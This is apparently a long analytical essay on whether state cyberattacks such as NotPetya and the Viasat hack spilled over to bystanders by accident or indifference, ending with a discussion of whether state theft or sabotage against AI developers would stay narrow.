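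The case for an accident usually begins with ESET, whose analysts wrote that the malware's creators had apparently "underestimated the malware' spreading capabilities." ESET had followed this group for months, so its opinion deserves some weight, but it gave little reason for it. The evidence its article offers is a hidden back door on M.E.Doc's server, which helps explain how the malware got in but not how far its creators expected it to spread. ESET may have been reasoning from the group's history, since its earlier targets were mostly Ukrainian banks. Schouwenberg objects that this history proves nothing about the aim in June. ESET's opinion is therefore only weak evidence of an accident.

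The limited search is somewhat better evidence. WannaCry had just shown that a worm carrying EternalBlue could spread around the world by itself, and NotPetya's makers used the exploit without WannaCry's internet-wide search. This suggests that they did not want to infect everyone. They may have thought that company networks would keep the worm within Ukrainian companies, or they may have left the search out because searching internal networks does more damage in less time. The limited search fits the punishment explanation just as well, because a worm that stays on company networks reaches exactly the firms with a Ukrainian connection. It is good evidence against a plan for worldwide damage, but it does little to help choose between the three explanations.

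### What XData can show

The XData ransomware, which the operators had pushed through M.E.Doc on 18 May, spread mostly in Ukraine. Like NotPetya, it stole passwords from a computer's memory and used them to copy itself across the local network. ESET thought the attackers had either missed their goal or been testing the method before a bigger strike. Someone then posted the master keys on a public forum, claiming that a thief had taken the original author's code and used it in Ukraine. ESET released a free decryption tool.

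XData supports the accident explanation if it led the operators to expect that its successor would also stay mostly in Ukraine. Both programs spread by themselves and came through the same channel. That expectation would have been a mistake if ESET is right that a clean M.E.Doc update had removed most of the back doors the day before XData's release. XData would then have been small because it started on few machines, and its reach would not have shown how fast such a program spreads inside a large company.

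The clean update was one of eleven without the back door that ESET counted between the three altered updates. The operators evidently did not control what Intellect Service released, so they could misjudge their own channel. But the misjudgement in May made the attack smaller than they had presumably planned, and it does not follow that they misjudged the worm in June. The clean update is weak evidence for an accident, and it depends on ESET's unconfirmed hypothesis.

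The operators' actions after May are stronger evidence of indifference. In the forty days between XData and NotPetya, they made the malware better at spreading by adding the two leaked exploits and a second Windows administration tool to their earlier method. NioGuard (2017) compared versions of the back door and found that only the June update had a command that could launch a file the way NotPetya was launched. This almost rules out NotPetya having been a test that escaped, because the operators built the means to release it and used it five days after the update went out. They might still have misjudged how far it would spread, but they had a month to consider this while they were extending its reach.

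### What the operators already knew

The group's own recent attacks are the strongest evidence that it could foresee harm abroad. In late 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, its hackers broke into Ukraine's State Treasury Service and used a dedicated connection to get into the Ministry of Finance. Between January and March 2017, ESET reported, the group broke into a Ukrainian software company and used its VPN links to get into several financial institutions. Hackers who had twice attacked one organisation through another's network would have known that Ukrainian companies had links to outsiders, and it is hard to believe they thought none of those links crossed the border.

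This is strong evidence that the spread outside Ukraine was not purely accidental. The operators may still have expected some foreign infections without foreseeing damage as extensive as the 40,000 computers disabled at Merck.

The EDRPOU numbers are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The operators could see which companies used the program and looked some of them up, so they could have learned that some of the program's users were foreign firms. Schouwenberg similarly argues in Vice that skilled attackers who knew Ukraine well and had been inside M.E.Doc for some time would have known they were exposing foreign firms, and he sees no sign that they tried to limit the attack to Ukrainian ones. But the numbers would also have been useful for ordinary spying, and the back door could fetch any file the operators asked for.

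NotPetya's lack of a kill switch is only slight evidence that its operators were indifferent to whether it spread beyond Ukraine. Operators who feared that spread would want some way to stop the worm, and this unit knew how to build controls into its tools. The indictment describes an earlier program, KillDisk, with settings for the date of destruction, the delay and the functions to use. But defenders can also find and use a kill switch, as they had with WannaCry, and the GRU might have left one out for that reason while still hoping that the worm would stay in Ukraine.

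The operators also kept delivering the malware for more than an hour after it reached Pennsylvania. Heritage Valley's first computer was infected at 11:23 GMT, and M.E.Doc's server was still forwarding visitors to a server in France at 12:31. This is only weak evidence of indifference, because it is unclear whether anyone in the unit knew about the foreign victims by then. The alleged celebration afterwards is even weaker evidence, because officers might have been celebrating the damage in Ukraine.

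The indictment's phrase about disregarding the consequences to innocent parties covers everything the unit did between 2015 and 2019, including the attacks on the Olympics and on French politicians. Its statement that NotPetya was "designed to spread to connected networks belonging to other victims" is more useful. If prosecutors have evidence that the operators designed it to reach other victims, that is very strong support for at least indifference. But they may only be describing the code, and anyone could see from the code that it was made to spread to connected networks.

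### Did Russia mean to punish foreign companies?

Cisco Talos found that every installation it studied had come through M.E.Doc, and concluded from this that the targets were Ukraine "and those organizations that chose to conduct business with Ukraine." The finding shows who was exposed, but an attacker interested only in Ukraine would also have chosen a program that most Ukrainian businesses use. The conclusion therefore adds little to the case that the attack was meant to punish organizations for doing business there.

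Schouwenberg's essay in Vice goes further. It suggests that NotPetya was a show of force, or a kind of economic sanction against countries and companies that dealt with Ukraine, and that the story of a worm out of control helped Moscow by limiting talk of a NATO response. He also wonders whether the operators included EternalBlue, which they hardly needed, so that the press would blame the NSA. If so, they expected the attack to draw attention well beyond Ukraine. But he admits that he has no direct evidence for this, and Russia may have benefited from the confusion without having planned it.

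The disguise is a problem for the punishment theory. Punishment works when its victims know why they are being punished, but the GRU disguised the attack as a criminal's ransom demand and denied it afterwards. Some companies got the message anyway, and within about a week Cisco Talos was advising any organisation with ties to Ukraine to isolate its systems there. But the timing, on the eve of Constitution Day, suggests that Ukrainians were the intended audience, and the indictment describes the attack as aimed at Ukrainian organisations, with the foreign damage resulting from the way the malware spread. The timing and the indictment both count moderately against punishment as the main purpose.

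Ukraine's cyberpolice confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine, which looks like an attack on anyone who used the M.E.Doc accounting program. If the operators had sent NotPetya mainly to foreign subsidiaries, that would have been strong evidence that they meant to punish foreign companies. The actual pattern does not rule out punishment as a second effect that they welcomed, which is roughly what the Columbia case study proposes.

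### The Russian victims

The New Jersey Appellate Division lists three large Russian companies among the infected: the oil producer Rosneft, the steelmaker Evraz and Home Credit bank. These infections are strong evidence that the operators did not intend all of NotPetya's effects, since the GRU had no reason to punish Rosneft, which the Russian state controls. If the malware reached these companies as it reached other foreign firms, through links to Ukraine, then the operators either did not foresee those links or did nothing about them.

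The damage to Russia's own oil industry is the best evidence that the spread beyond Ukraine was an accident. Russian officers may well not have cared about a Danish shipping company, but they are less likely to have been indifferent to their own country's oil industry. Even an operator who did not care about harm abroad would probably have added a check for Russian computers, if only to avoid trouble with superiors. ESET, Microsoft and Cisco Talos reported no such check in NotPetya, and the code that singled out Kaspersky's antivirus, a Russian product, made the damage worse on machines that ran it.

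The evidence is moderate, though, because indifference can also explain the infections in Russia. The officers may have expected little damage there, and if Johansmeyer's estimate is roughly right, there was little. They may also have thought that infected Russian companies would make a denial more believable, and Moscow did later point to them. There is no evidence that anyone planned this, and risking Rosneft for it would have been odd.

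Indifference, probably combined with a misjudgement of scale, best explains the evidence. The operators had recently used links between organisations to reach their targets, and they could identify the companies they were about to infect. They made the malware spread better and left out checks that would have been easy to add. They probably expected some foreign firms to suffer, but the extent of the harm, particularly in Russia, probably surprised them. The evidence that they intended the spread as punishment is mostly that punishment would have made sense for Russia.

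### What would settle the question

The GRU's plan for the operation would settle most of the question. It might name the intended victims, or include an estimate of the spread and a decision to accept it. A report written afterwards would show whether the GRU considered the damage abroad a success or an error, and messages between the officers in the first hours or testimony from one of them could show the same. Schouwenberg doubts that the public will see such material unless a rival intelligence service is willing to expose its sources.

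The Merck lawsuit did not produce it either, despite the money at stake and the extensive evidence the parties exchanged. They disputed who was responsible for the attack, but the New Jersey Appellate Division notes that the trial court never had to decide, because the wording of the insurers' war exclusion did not cover the attack.

Some useful evidence could be found without a source in Moscow. The French server would have shown whether the operators answered every company or only some. They wiped it, but investigators may have recovered part of its contents. M.E.Doc's customers could supply the same information. If many Ukrainian firms had the June back door, contacted the server during those three hours and received nothing, then someone was choosing which firms to infect. If nearly all of them received NotPetya, the operators could have chosen but did not. Neither Cisco Talos's report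 nor ESET's includes this comparison.

The main conclusion about containment does not depend on whether the operators misjudged the spread or accepted harm beyond their target, because the claim fails either way. Even a wish to punish foreign companies would not explain the harm to Heritage Valley or Rosneft. That harm contradicts both the on-target and the intended-effects versions of the claim, whatever the officers intended. The small-harm version depends on the size of the losses, which motive does not change.

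Motive matters for preventing another NotPetya. An operator who misjudged the spread might contain the next attack better with more testing and a simple location check. An operator who expected and accepted the harm already had the means to prevent most of it, and would need a reason to use them.

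## What state operations since 2017 show about spillover

NotPetya's operators could have kept most of the harm inside Ukraine but did not. How typical that looks depends a good deal on which other state operations NotPetya is compared with.

### Which operations to count

A spillover rate is the number of operations that harmed bystanders divided by the total number of operations, and nobody knows the total. CSIS's *Significant Cyber Incidents*, a timeline kept by a Washington think tank, illustrates the difficulty. It covers attacks on government agencies and on defence and high-tech companies, along with economic crimes costing more than a million dollars. An entry for September 2026 reports that China-linked hackers impersonated an employee of the AI company Anthropic and former U.S. officials to phish experts on AI policy. Phishing, which tricks people into giving up access to their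 accounts, is very unlikely to wipe a stranger's computer. Counting operations like this one makes any spillover rate look low, and Aitel saw the same problem in putting spying tools and attack tools under one definition.

Even among destructive operations alone, the spillover rate can vary widely depending on which ones are counted. Of the five that Maschmeyer studied, two (NotPetya and BadRabbit), or 40%, harmed people outside Ukraine. Fortune (2022) reported Microsoft's finding that groups with known or suspected GRU ties had used wipers in two to three incidents a week since the eve of Russia's full-scale invasion, or roughly 18 to 27 incidents in the nine weeks before the article appeared. If only one of those did serious harm abroad, the rate is about 5%. Both rates are for Russian operations against Ukraine.

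Secrecy also distorts any estimate of how often operations spill over because, as Acton pointed out, attacks that affect only their targets are easier to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two of ten known operations spilled over, a rate of 20%. If there were also 90 secret operations that harmed no bystanders, the true rate would be 2%. But bystanders do not always recognise or report harm, and if ten of those 90 had harmed bystanders, the true rate would be 12%.

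Large spillovers are easier to count because an attack that disables companies in many countries can hardly stay secret. The count per decade is therefore fairly reliable, but a rate per operation is close to guesswork.

### Five cases besides NotPetya

The best-known comparison cases are famous partly because they caused trouble, so the share of them that spilled over doesn't show how often state operations spill over in general.

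| Operation | Target | Route beyond the target | Extent | Who blames whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | None in particular | Worm that searched the whole internet | Hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries | U.S. and UK governments: North Korea |
| Olympic Destroyer, February 2018 | Winter Olympics in South Korea | Little known spread beyond the Games and their suppliers | Thousands of computers supporting the Games | U.S. indictment: GRU Unit 74455 |
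| Exchange servers, early 2021 | Organisations worth spying on | Mass break-ins that left servers open to others | More than 30,000 servers | U.S. and UK governments: Chinese state |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Probably the Ukrainian military | Satellite network shared with civilians | Tens of thousands of customers outside Ukraine | UK, U.S. and EU: Russia |
| HermeticWiper, February 2022 | Ukrainian government bodies, banks and contractors | Contractors' computers abroad | Hundreds of machines in Ukraine, others in Latvia and Lithuania | Microsoft, with moderate confidence: GRU Unit 74455 |

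WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017, less than seven weeks before NotPetya, and reached organisations with no connection to one another. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments and operations. Calling this spillover is awkward because no particular target is known. WannaCry demanded a ransom from anyone the worm reached, which made everyone a target. The on-target version of the containment claim therefore holds, but only because there were no bystanders. The small-harm version fails, because even the lower of the published estimates for WannaCry is $4 billion. Since a different state released WannaCry, it also makes NotPetya look less like a peculiarity of the GRU.

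Olympic Destroyer is a better case for the containment view. According to the American indictment, less than eight months after releasing NotPetya, the same unit used this malware against computers supporting the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics. Like NotPetya, it could copy itself across a network with stolen passwords, but the known damage stayed close to the Games. The likely reason is that the operators planted it in networks that served one event, whereas NotPetya had entered many kinds of businesses through M.E.Doc.

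The break-ins to Microsoft Exchange email servers were espionage, and the intruders are not known to have wiped anything. But they left hidden programs on many servers that let outsiders control the machines, and criminals soon exploited the flaws the intruders had used. Thousands of organisations of little interest to Beijing had to rush to patch and clean their servers. The harm resembles what Stuxnet did to Chevron, on a much larger scale. Spying that targets thousands of organisations at once can harm bystanders even if it destroys nothing.

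### Viasat and the wind turbines

Viasat, an American company, sold broadband in Europe through a satellite called KA-SAT. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN appliance and moved to the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. At about 03:02 GMT on 24 February 2022, modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic, which knocked other users offline. From about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe went offline over 45 minutes. The attackers had sent these modems legitimate management commands that overwrote key data in their memory, which left them unable to connect.

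The attack on Viasat began about an hour before Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion* (2022), the primary target was believed to be the Ukrainian military. Viasat counted several thousand affected customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe, so most of the victims were outside Ukraine, whereas most of the machines NotPetya infected were in Ukraine. *Major Cyber Incident*, a profile by EuRepoC, a European research consortium that tracks cyber incidents, notes that the operation is widely seen as the most disruptive cyber operation of the war, though it had limited effect on the military campaign.

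The wind turbines are the most cited example of the harm. Enercon, a German manufacturer, used the satellite link to monitor and service turbines remotely. evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online*, which reproduces a company statement, reports that the disruption affected about 30,000 satellite terminals, including those of 5,800 Enercon turbines in central Europe with more than 10 gigawatts of capacity. The turbines kept generating. According to an earlier company statement on evwind, they would run in automatic mode until the link returned, and grid operators could still limit their output. Without remote monitoring, Enercon asked owners to report faults themselves. Reconnecting just over 95% of the turbines took nearly eight weeks, until 19 April, and was done mostly with new modems or mobile connections. Enercon described the disruption as collateral damage.

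Accounts differ on how badly the modems were damaged. The British government quoted Viasat as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired." Six weeks earlier, Viasat had reported that a factory reset would fully restore them and that it was replacing many because this was quicker. It had already shipped nearly 30,000 replacements. The company's technical account is probably the better guide to the modems' condition, though the distinction made no difference to wind farm owners waiting for a technician.

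The attackers of Viasat's network did not need a worm. They sent commands from one place, and the harm crossed borders because Ukrainian users shared the network with households and businesses all over Europe. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om russiske cyberangrep mot Ukraina* (2022) reproduces the European Union's declaration on the attack, which calls the outages "indiscriminate." That word may not fit the method, since Viasat describes the commands as "targeted." Viasat does not explain whether the attackers could have sent them only to modems in Ukraine. The attack opened with a flood of traffic from modems there, which is weak evidence that the attackers could identify at least some Ukrainian modems. If they could have limited the attack to Ukraine and did not, they made the same choice as NotPetya's operators, who did not use the EDRPOU numbers to limit their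 attack.

The Viasat attack contradicts the claim that harm stays on the target. The claim that harm stays within what the attacker intended is doubtful here, while the claim that harm stays small holds up fairly well. Tens of thousands of people lost internet service and Viasat had to replace many modems, but there is no sign of losses like those NotPetya caused at Maersk or Merck.

### HermeticWiper and the meaning of a border

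HermeticWiper struck on 23 February 2022, hours before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. ESET found it on hundreds of machines in Ukraine. Symantec found it at a Ukrainian bank and at two Ukrainian government contractors. Zero Day's *Second Wiper Attack Strikes Systems in Ukraine and Two Neighboring Countries* (2022) reported that the contractors' infected machines were in Latvia and Lithuania. Symantec found no infected machines at the contractors' offices in Ukraine.

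Vikram Thakur of Symantec called the attack "extremely targeted", while press coverage at the time described it as reaching Ukraine's neighbours. He thought the operators had picked organisations for the work they did, regardless of where their computers were. The way the malware arrived supports him, because an operator who installs malware with an administrator's tools generally knows whose network it is. The attackers had been inside one victim's network since 12 November and another's since 23 December. They seem to have pushed out the wiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature that administrators use to change many machines at once.

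If Thakur is right, HermeticWiper involved no spillover in Latvia and Lithuania, because the contractors were targets. The Council on Foreign Relations codes it that way in *Targeting of Latvian, Lithuanian, and Ukrainian computer systems* (2022), an entry in its tracker of state operations that lists systems in all three countries as victims. A researcher who defined spillover as damage outside the enemy's territory would code the same facts as spillover into two members of NATO. Small differences like this matter a great deal when there are so few cases.

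Responsibility for the HermeticWiper attack is less certain than for NotPetya. CCDCOE's *HermeticWiper malware attack (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by a NATO-accredited research centre, reports that Microsoft linked the intrusions to Unit 74455 with moderate confidence and that Russia has denied involvement.

### Why no second NotPetya came in 2022

Many people expected Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine to bring another attack like NotPetya. In March, President Biden told American business leaders to strengthen their defences, and in June the European Parliament briefing *Russia's War on Ukraine* (2022) warned that a large attack could "quickly spill over into other countries." Russia carried out many destructive cyberattacks, but no worm spread worldwide.

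Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine*, published the same month, attributes this to restraint. It contrasts NotPetya, which could jump from one network domain to another, with the wipers of 2022, which Russia had been "careful" to confine to particular domains inside Ukraine. Microsoft could see where the wipers ran on more of these networks than almost anyone, but "careful" is its judgement about why they did not spread further. That account is also hard to reconcile with the affected machines in Latvia and Lithuania.

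Russia had reasons to be careful. NotPetya had brought sanctions and indictments, and wrecking a port in a NATO country in the first week of a war would have been much riskier than doing it in 2017. The same group had already cut back on automatic spread in BadRabbit. But if fear of a Western response governed what the GRU did, one would expect to see restraint in the first hour of the invasion, which is when Russia's attack on Viasat cut off tens of thousands of customers across Europe.

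Better defence certainly prevented some harm. Fortune reported that Microsoft and ESET had helped Ukraine stop an attempt in April to cut power to millions of people. Companies had also had five years to install the fix for EternalBlue. But Microsoft still counted destructive attacks on 48 Ukrainian agencies and enterprises. The intruders typically broke into hundreds of computers, then spread malware to destroy the data on thousands of others. Since defenders could not keep wipers out of those networks, their defences probably did not deter anyone from writing a worm. And if defences had stopped a worm from infecting computers abroad, security companies would have detected it reaching protected machines in many countries, as they did with NotPetya.

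The remaining possibility is that the operators simply used tools that do not spread. An intruder who already holds an administrator's password can destroy a whole network without a worm. Preparing a channel like M.E.Doc took months, and another program installed at most of a country's businesses would be hard to find. The operators were also carrying out two or three wiper incidents a week, a pace that favours tools they already have. They had not entirely given up self-copying code. ESET's *IsaacWiper and HermeticWizard* describes a worm that spread HermeticWiper, but only within local networks.

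Restraint and choice of tools overlap, because an operator who wants to avoid spillover will choose tools that stay put. What would separate the explanations is evidence about the alternatives the operators had:

- A location check in the code, or an option that switches off spreading, would point to restraint. So would a case where the attackers controlled a multinational's whole network and wiped only the Ukrainian part.
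- Detections of self-spreading malware at protected companies abroad would point to defence.
- Wipers with no means of leaving a network, and no added safeguards, fit an operator who had no use for a worm.
- Orders or messages from the GRU would show whether anyone discussed the risk of harm abroad.

The public evidence mostly fits the third explanation, convenience. The attackers deployed HermeticWiper where they already had access, including across a border, and the Viasat attack disabled whatever shared the network. Some restraint about worms in particular is plausible, and the GRU may well have disliked the risk as well as having no need to take it. Defence better explains why certain attacks failed than why nobody attempted a repeat of NotPetya.

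If the operators learned restraint from 2017, it could last for some time, though it would weaken in a government that felt it had little left to lose. If they only lacked a convenient channel, a similar worm could spread through the next widely trusted program with a neglected update server.

### A list of 24 catastrophes

The longest record of large cyber losses is Johansmeyer's list of 24 "cyber catastrophes" since 1998. Each event had many victims and cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars, a threshold he chose because $1 billion would have excluded two events. The losses total about $356 billion. NotPetya ranks tenth, at $13 billion after inflation. That is a little below the average of $14.8 billion but well above the median of about $5 billion, because a few very large events raise the average.

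Writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he identifies only three of the 24 as offensive cyber operations: WannaCry, NotPetya and Yaha, which he attributes to India. Together they cost about $40 billion, and Yaha accounted for more than half of that.

Johansmeyer is candid about the list's weaknesses. He expects "methodological purists" to cringe, and he calls his figure for a 1998 virus "loosely ring-fenced guesswork." The problems are real:

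- He settled the figures for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen largely because they matched estimates from a firm called mi2g. Those four events make up $203 billion, or 57% of the total. Other experts accused mi2g of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. Johansmeyer, rather oddly, takes the criticism as perhaps the best sign of its credibility.
- The entries measure different things. The $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare is what its parent company expected to lose, a direct loss, while the $1 billion for CDK, which supplies software to car dealers, is what the dealers lost, a customer loss.
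- CrowdStrike, the most recent large outage, came from a security company's faulty update and was not an attack. The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, by Johansmeyer himself, separates it from the three attacks of 2023 and 2024.
- He told War on the Rocks that the four events of those two years cost $8 billion to $10 billion together. In his table they come to $5.3 billion.

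The comparison with natural disasters has a similar problem. In his slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, Johansmeyer (2026) puts disaster losses for 2024 at $635.8 billion, nearly twice the total for all cyber catastrophes since 1998. His article puts them at $320 billion, slightly less than that total. His broad point still holds, because disasters cost far more per year than cyber catastrophes on either figure.

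The error that matters more here concerns Yaha, a worm that spread by email in 2002 and 2003. Reports from the time attribute it to private hackers. According to Help Net Security's *Worm Launches Attack on Pakistan Govt Website*, one version carried the signature of a group calling itself the Indian Snakes and tried to overload the Pakistani government's website. Iqbal's United Press International report, *India, Pakistan conflict enters computers* (2003), described a later version that infected hundreds of thousands of computers in more than 100 countries and carried taunts aimed at a rival gang in Pakistan. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2003) quoted internet providers who said the worm had crippled their industry and who also blamed Indian hackers.

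A consultant at the security company Sophos told Datamation that the gang behind Yaha denied any political motive and claimed to be fighting for "cybercrime supremacy." The Tribune's *LoC, cricket pitch and cyberspace* (2003), an Indian newspaper article, reported that hackers from both India and Pakistan released Yaha worms. Johansmeyer's paper says only that Yaha arose from a conflict between the two countries. None of this shows that the Indian government wrote the worm, ordered it or knew about it. Yet Johansmeyer lists it under India in his article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, and he suggests in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* that it may be the only case of cyber war "with scale."

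Its cost is no more certain, since the $11.1 billion figure (about $22 billion today) comes from a single estimate. Some evidence also points the other way. Datamation reported that the version released in March 2003 had spread slowly and done little damage, although the earlier version that Iqbal described was clearly much more widespread.

Without Yaha, the list contains two state operations, WannaCry and NotPetya, which together cost $18.2 billion, about 5% of the total. Most of the other losses came from email worms and similar malware of the early 2000s. Fourteen of the events, with 82% of the losses, date from 1998 to 2004. The list is therefore much better evidence about the early internet than about how governments behave. Johansmeyer cannot yet explain why losses have declined since then, and the decline does not show that governments have become more careful.

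### How often, and how much

Large spillover from state operations has been rare. There were two events above $800 million in the 27 years from 1998 to 2024, or one every 13 or 14 years. One of them, WannaCry, may have had no particular target to spill over from. The two are closer to one episode than to two independent events, because both fell in the same seven weeks of 2017 and used the same leaked exploit, though stolen passwords probably did more than the exploit to spread NotPetya.

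The years without a repeat since 2017 are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. Suppose that such events arrive at random at the rate of two in 27 years. In the seven years from 2018 to 2024 one would expect

7 × 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.5 events,

and the chance of seeing none is e^−0.52, or about 60%. If the count starts in 2007, when large state operations were becoming more common, the chance is still a little under half. The quiet period is about what one would expect if nothing had changed, and it cannot tell learned restraint from luck. The latest event on Johansmeyer's list dates from 2024, so the count also leaves open whether destructive operations by Russia, Iran or anyone else in 2025 and 2026 have spilled over on a large scale.

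Smaller spillover is clearly more common than Johansmeyer's list shows. The list omits both the Viasat attack and the Exchange break-ins, which imposed costs on thousands of organisations. Johansmeyer can include only events with a published estimate, and he acknowledges that smaller ones attract little attention. There is no good way to tell how many are missing.

Losses from state cyber operations are very unequal. By Johansmeyer's figures, WannaCry and NotPetya together cost $18.2 billion, about 71% of it from NotPetya. WannaCry would be the larger of the two if NotPetya's cost were taken as the $3.3 billion of losses traceable to its victims instead of the White House's $10 billion, but the two would still account for most of the known loss. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* puts the total economic impact of SolarWinds at under $200 million. It would take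 more than 90 operations of that cost to equal WannaCry and NotPetya combined.

The expected harm from state operations therefore depends mainly on how likely a government is to release something like NotPetya again. Two events in 27 years give only a rough idea of that likelihood, and they don't set an upper limit on the damage the next one could do.

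## The assumption that operations against AI developers will be narrow

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have become an obvious target for states. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that China and Russia may try to steal from the data centres these companies use, or to sabotage AI systems that armies and industry rely on. Thieves can copy a developer's secrets or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Sabotage damages or delays the developer's work.

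People who discuss operations against AI developers often picture one government deliberately targeting one developer, with little harm to anyone else. Hardly anyone states this as a prediction, but it shows, mostly in how writers rank attacks by severity and which attacks they choose to study.

### Where the assumption appears

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gave the idea of states sabotaging each other's AI projects its present form. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a rival gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a government will disable the project before the rival can finish it. If governments all expect this, they will be less willing to race for a monopoly. *Superintelligence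 Strategy* calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the three predicted that it would "become the default regime."

They arrange the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation:

1. Espionage, to learn about the rival's project.
2. Covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run.
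3. Overt cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling or on power plants nearby.
4. Physical strikes on data centres.
5. Broader hostilities, including threats to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that a government could disable a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout," which is about as close as they come to assuming that the harm would be narrow. They advise building data centres in remote places to limit collateral damage, and they want governments to avoid attacking data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services." They also want each side to make its readiness to sabotage known beforehand, so that nobody misreads an attack and escalates needlessly. They don't expect all sabotage to be narrow, since the last rung of their escalation ladder is deliberately broad, but their scheme does require that a government can choose a rung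 and stay on it.

Following the advice about remote sites also protects people much better from missiles than from malware. The thousands of miles between Merck's Ukrainian server and New Jersey did not slow NotPetya down.

Other writers' rankings of possible attacks show the assumption more clearly. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists six ways in which China might attack American AI development, "in ascending order of severity." Cyberattacks are at the bottom, below hiring criminals to cut cables, and nuclear detonations are at the top. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also lists cyberattacks first and reserves the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains for "more extreme cases." This order makes sense if a cyberattack stays in one data centre, but NotPetya cost Maersk alone $250 million to $300 million, and few criminals could do that much damage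 by cutting cables.

Some advice depends on ranking cyberattacks as less dangerous than missile strikes. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, suggests that anyone who favours MAIM should not want developers to reach the highest security level, because governments that can still use cyberattacks are less likely to use missiles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises MAIM on related grounds, arguing that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on ballistic missiles alone, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation." Both are probably right that malware is the lesser danger, but the gap is smaller if the malware can spread to hospitals and ports.

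The literature on theft has a different gap. The standard work is *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts to work out how developers could protect their weights. It defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, and five matching security levels. RAND limited the study "exclusively" to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, though it acknowledged that protecting a model from tampering and keeping it running also matter. The wider harm that concerned RAND was what a thief might do with a stolen model.

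*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the framework to the techniques and know-how behind the models. It identified 44 ways to obtain them and again focused on theft or leakage. Both reports study theft without claiming that sabotage is unlikely, so neither assumes that operations against AI developers will be narrow. But a security team that relied only on these reports to understand state attackers would still be preparing for careful, targeted theft.

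Some research has begun to address the sabotage of AI models. IAPS's *AI Integrity* argues that integrity gets too little attention and treats sabotage as a separate kind of attack. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings designed to protect models against manipulation as well as theft. Both focus on harm to the model and its owner and leave open the effects on bystanders.

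### Four premises

Anyone who concludes that operations against AI developers will be narrow needs four premises:

1. The operator's aim is theft or selective sabotage.
2. The operator can limit the effects.
3. The operator wants to limit them.
4. An attack can disable the developer without also disabling its suppliers and customers.

Most state hacking is spying, which supports the premise that operations against AI developers will have narrow aims. The assumption also requires that states can limit the effects of an operation and that they want to. These are separate premises, since NotPetya's operators could have kept most of the harm inside Ukraine and did not. Stuxnet's designers were both able and willing to limit the effects, but only after years of preparation.

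The premise about suppliers and customers looks the weakest. RAND assumed in 2024 that commercial models must be available online nearly all the time, and noted that this limits how far a developer can isolate them. Developers also rent computing from cloud companies that serve many other businesses. A physical attack has already shown how harm can spread. Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, the attack caused regional outages. This doesn't show that a cyberattack on an AI developer must harm its customers, since an operator who only wants to copy a file need not interrupt anything.

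### Why a thief would be careful

There is a good case for expecting theft to be narrow, because a thief can copy a model's weights without damaging the developer's network and would gain nothing more by damaging it. In 2024 RAND cited a reported $78 million in computing to train GPT-4, against an estimated cost of under half a cent to produce each thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model. A government that copied the weights would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model.

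Copying also takes time. RAND put the weights of the largest models at terabytes, and thought that their size made theft easier to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief copies two terabytes at 20 megabits per second to avoid attention:

(2 × 8 × 10¹² bits) ÷ (2 × 10⁷ bits per second) = 800,000 seconds, or about nine days.

Any disturbance during those nine days could lead investigators to the traffic. A worm spreading through other companies would make discovery more likely, because dozens of security teams would be looking for its entry point at once.

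One stolen copy is also unlikely to be enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, or roughly a threefold gain in efficiency a year. Stolen weights and techniques therefore become outdated quickly, and a thief who can return for the next model has reason to protect that access. Many thefts may not involve malware that spreads. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated the use of human sources as highly feasible for every class of attacker, since a researcher can give away an idea in conversation.

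The argument has limits. Secrecy matters much less once a thief has the particular model they wanted, because nobody can take the copy back. The thief may also get in through a supplier with many other customers. The Exchange break-ins, in which spies left thousands of servers open to criminals, show that a state can steal carelessly. But destruction on NotPetya's scale would be a strange choice for a government that wanted a model's weights.

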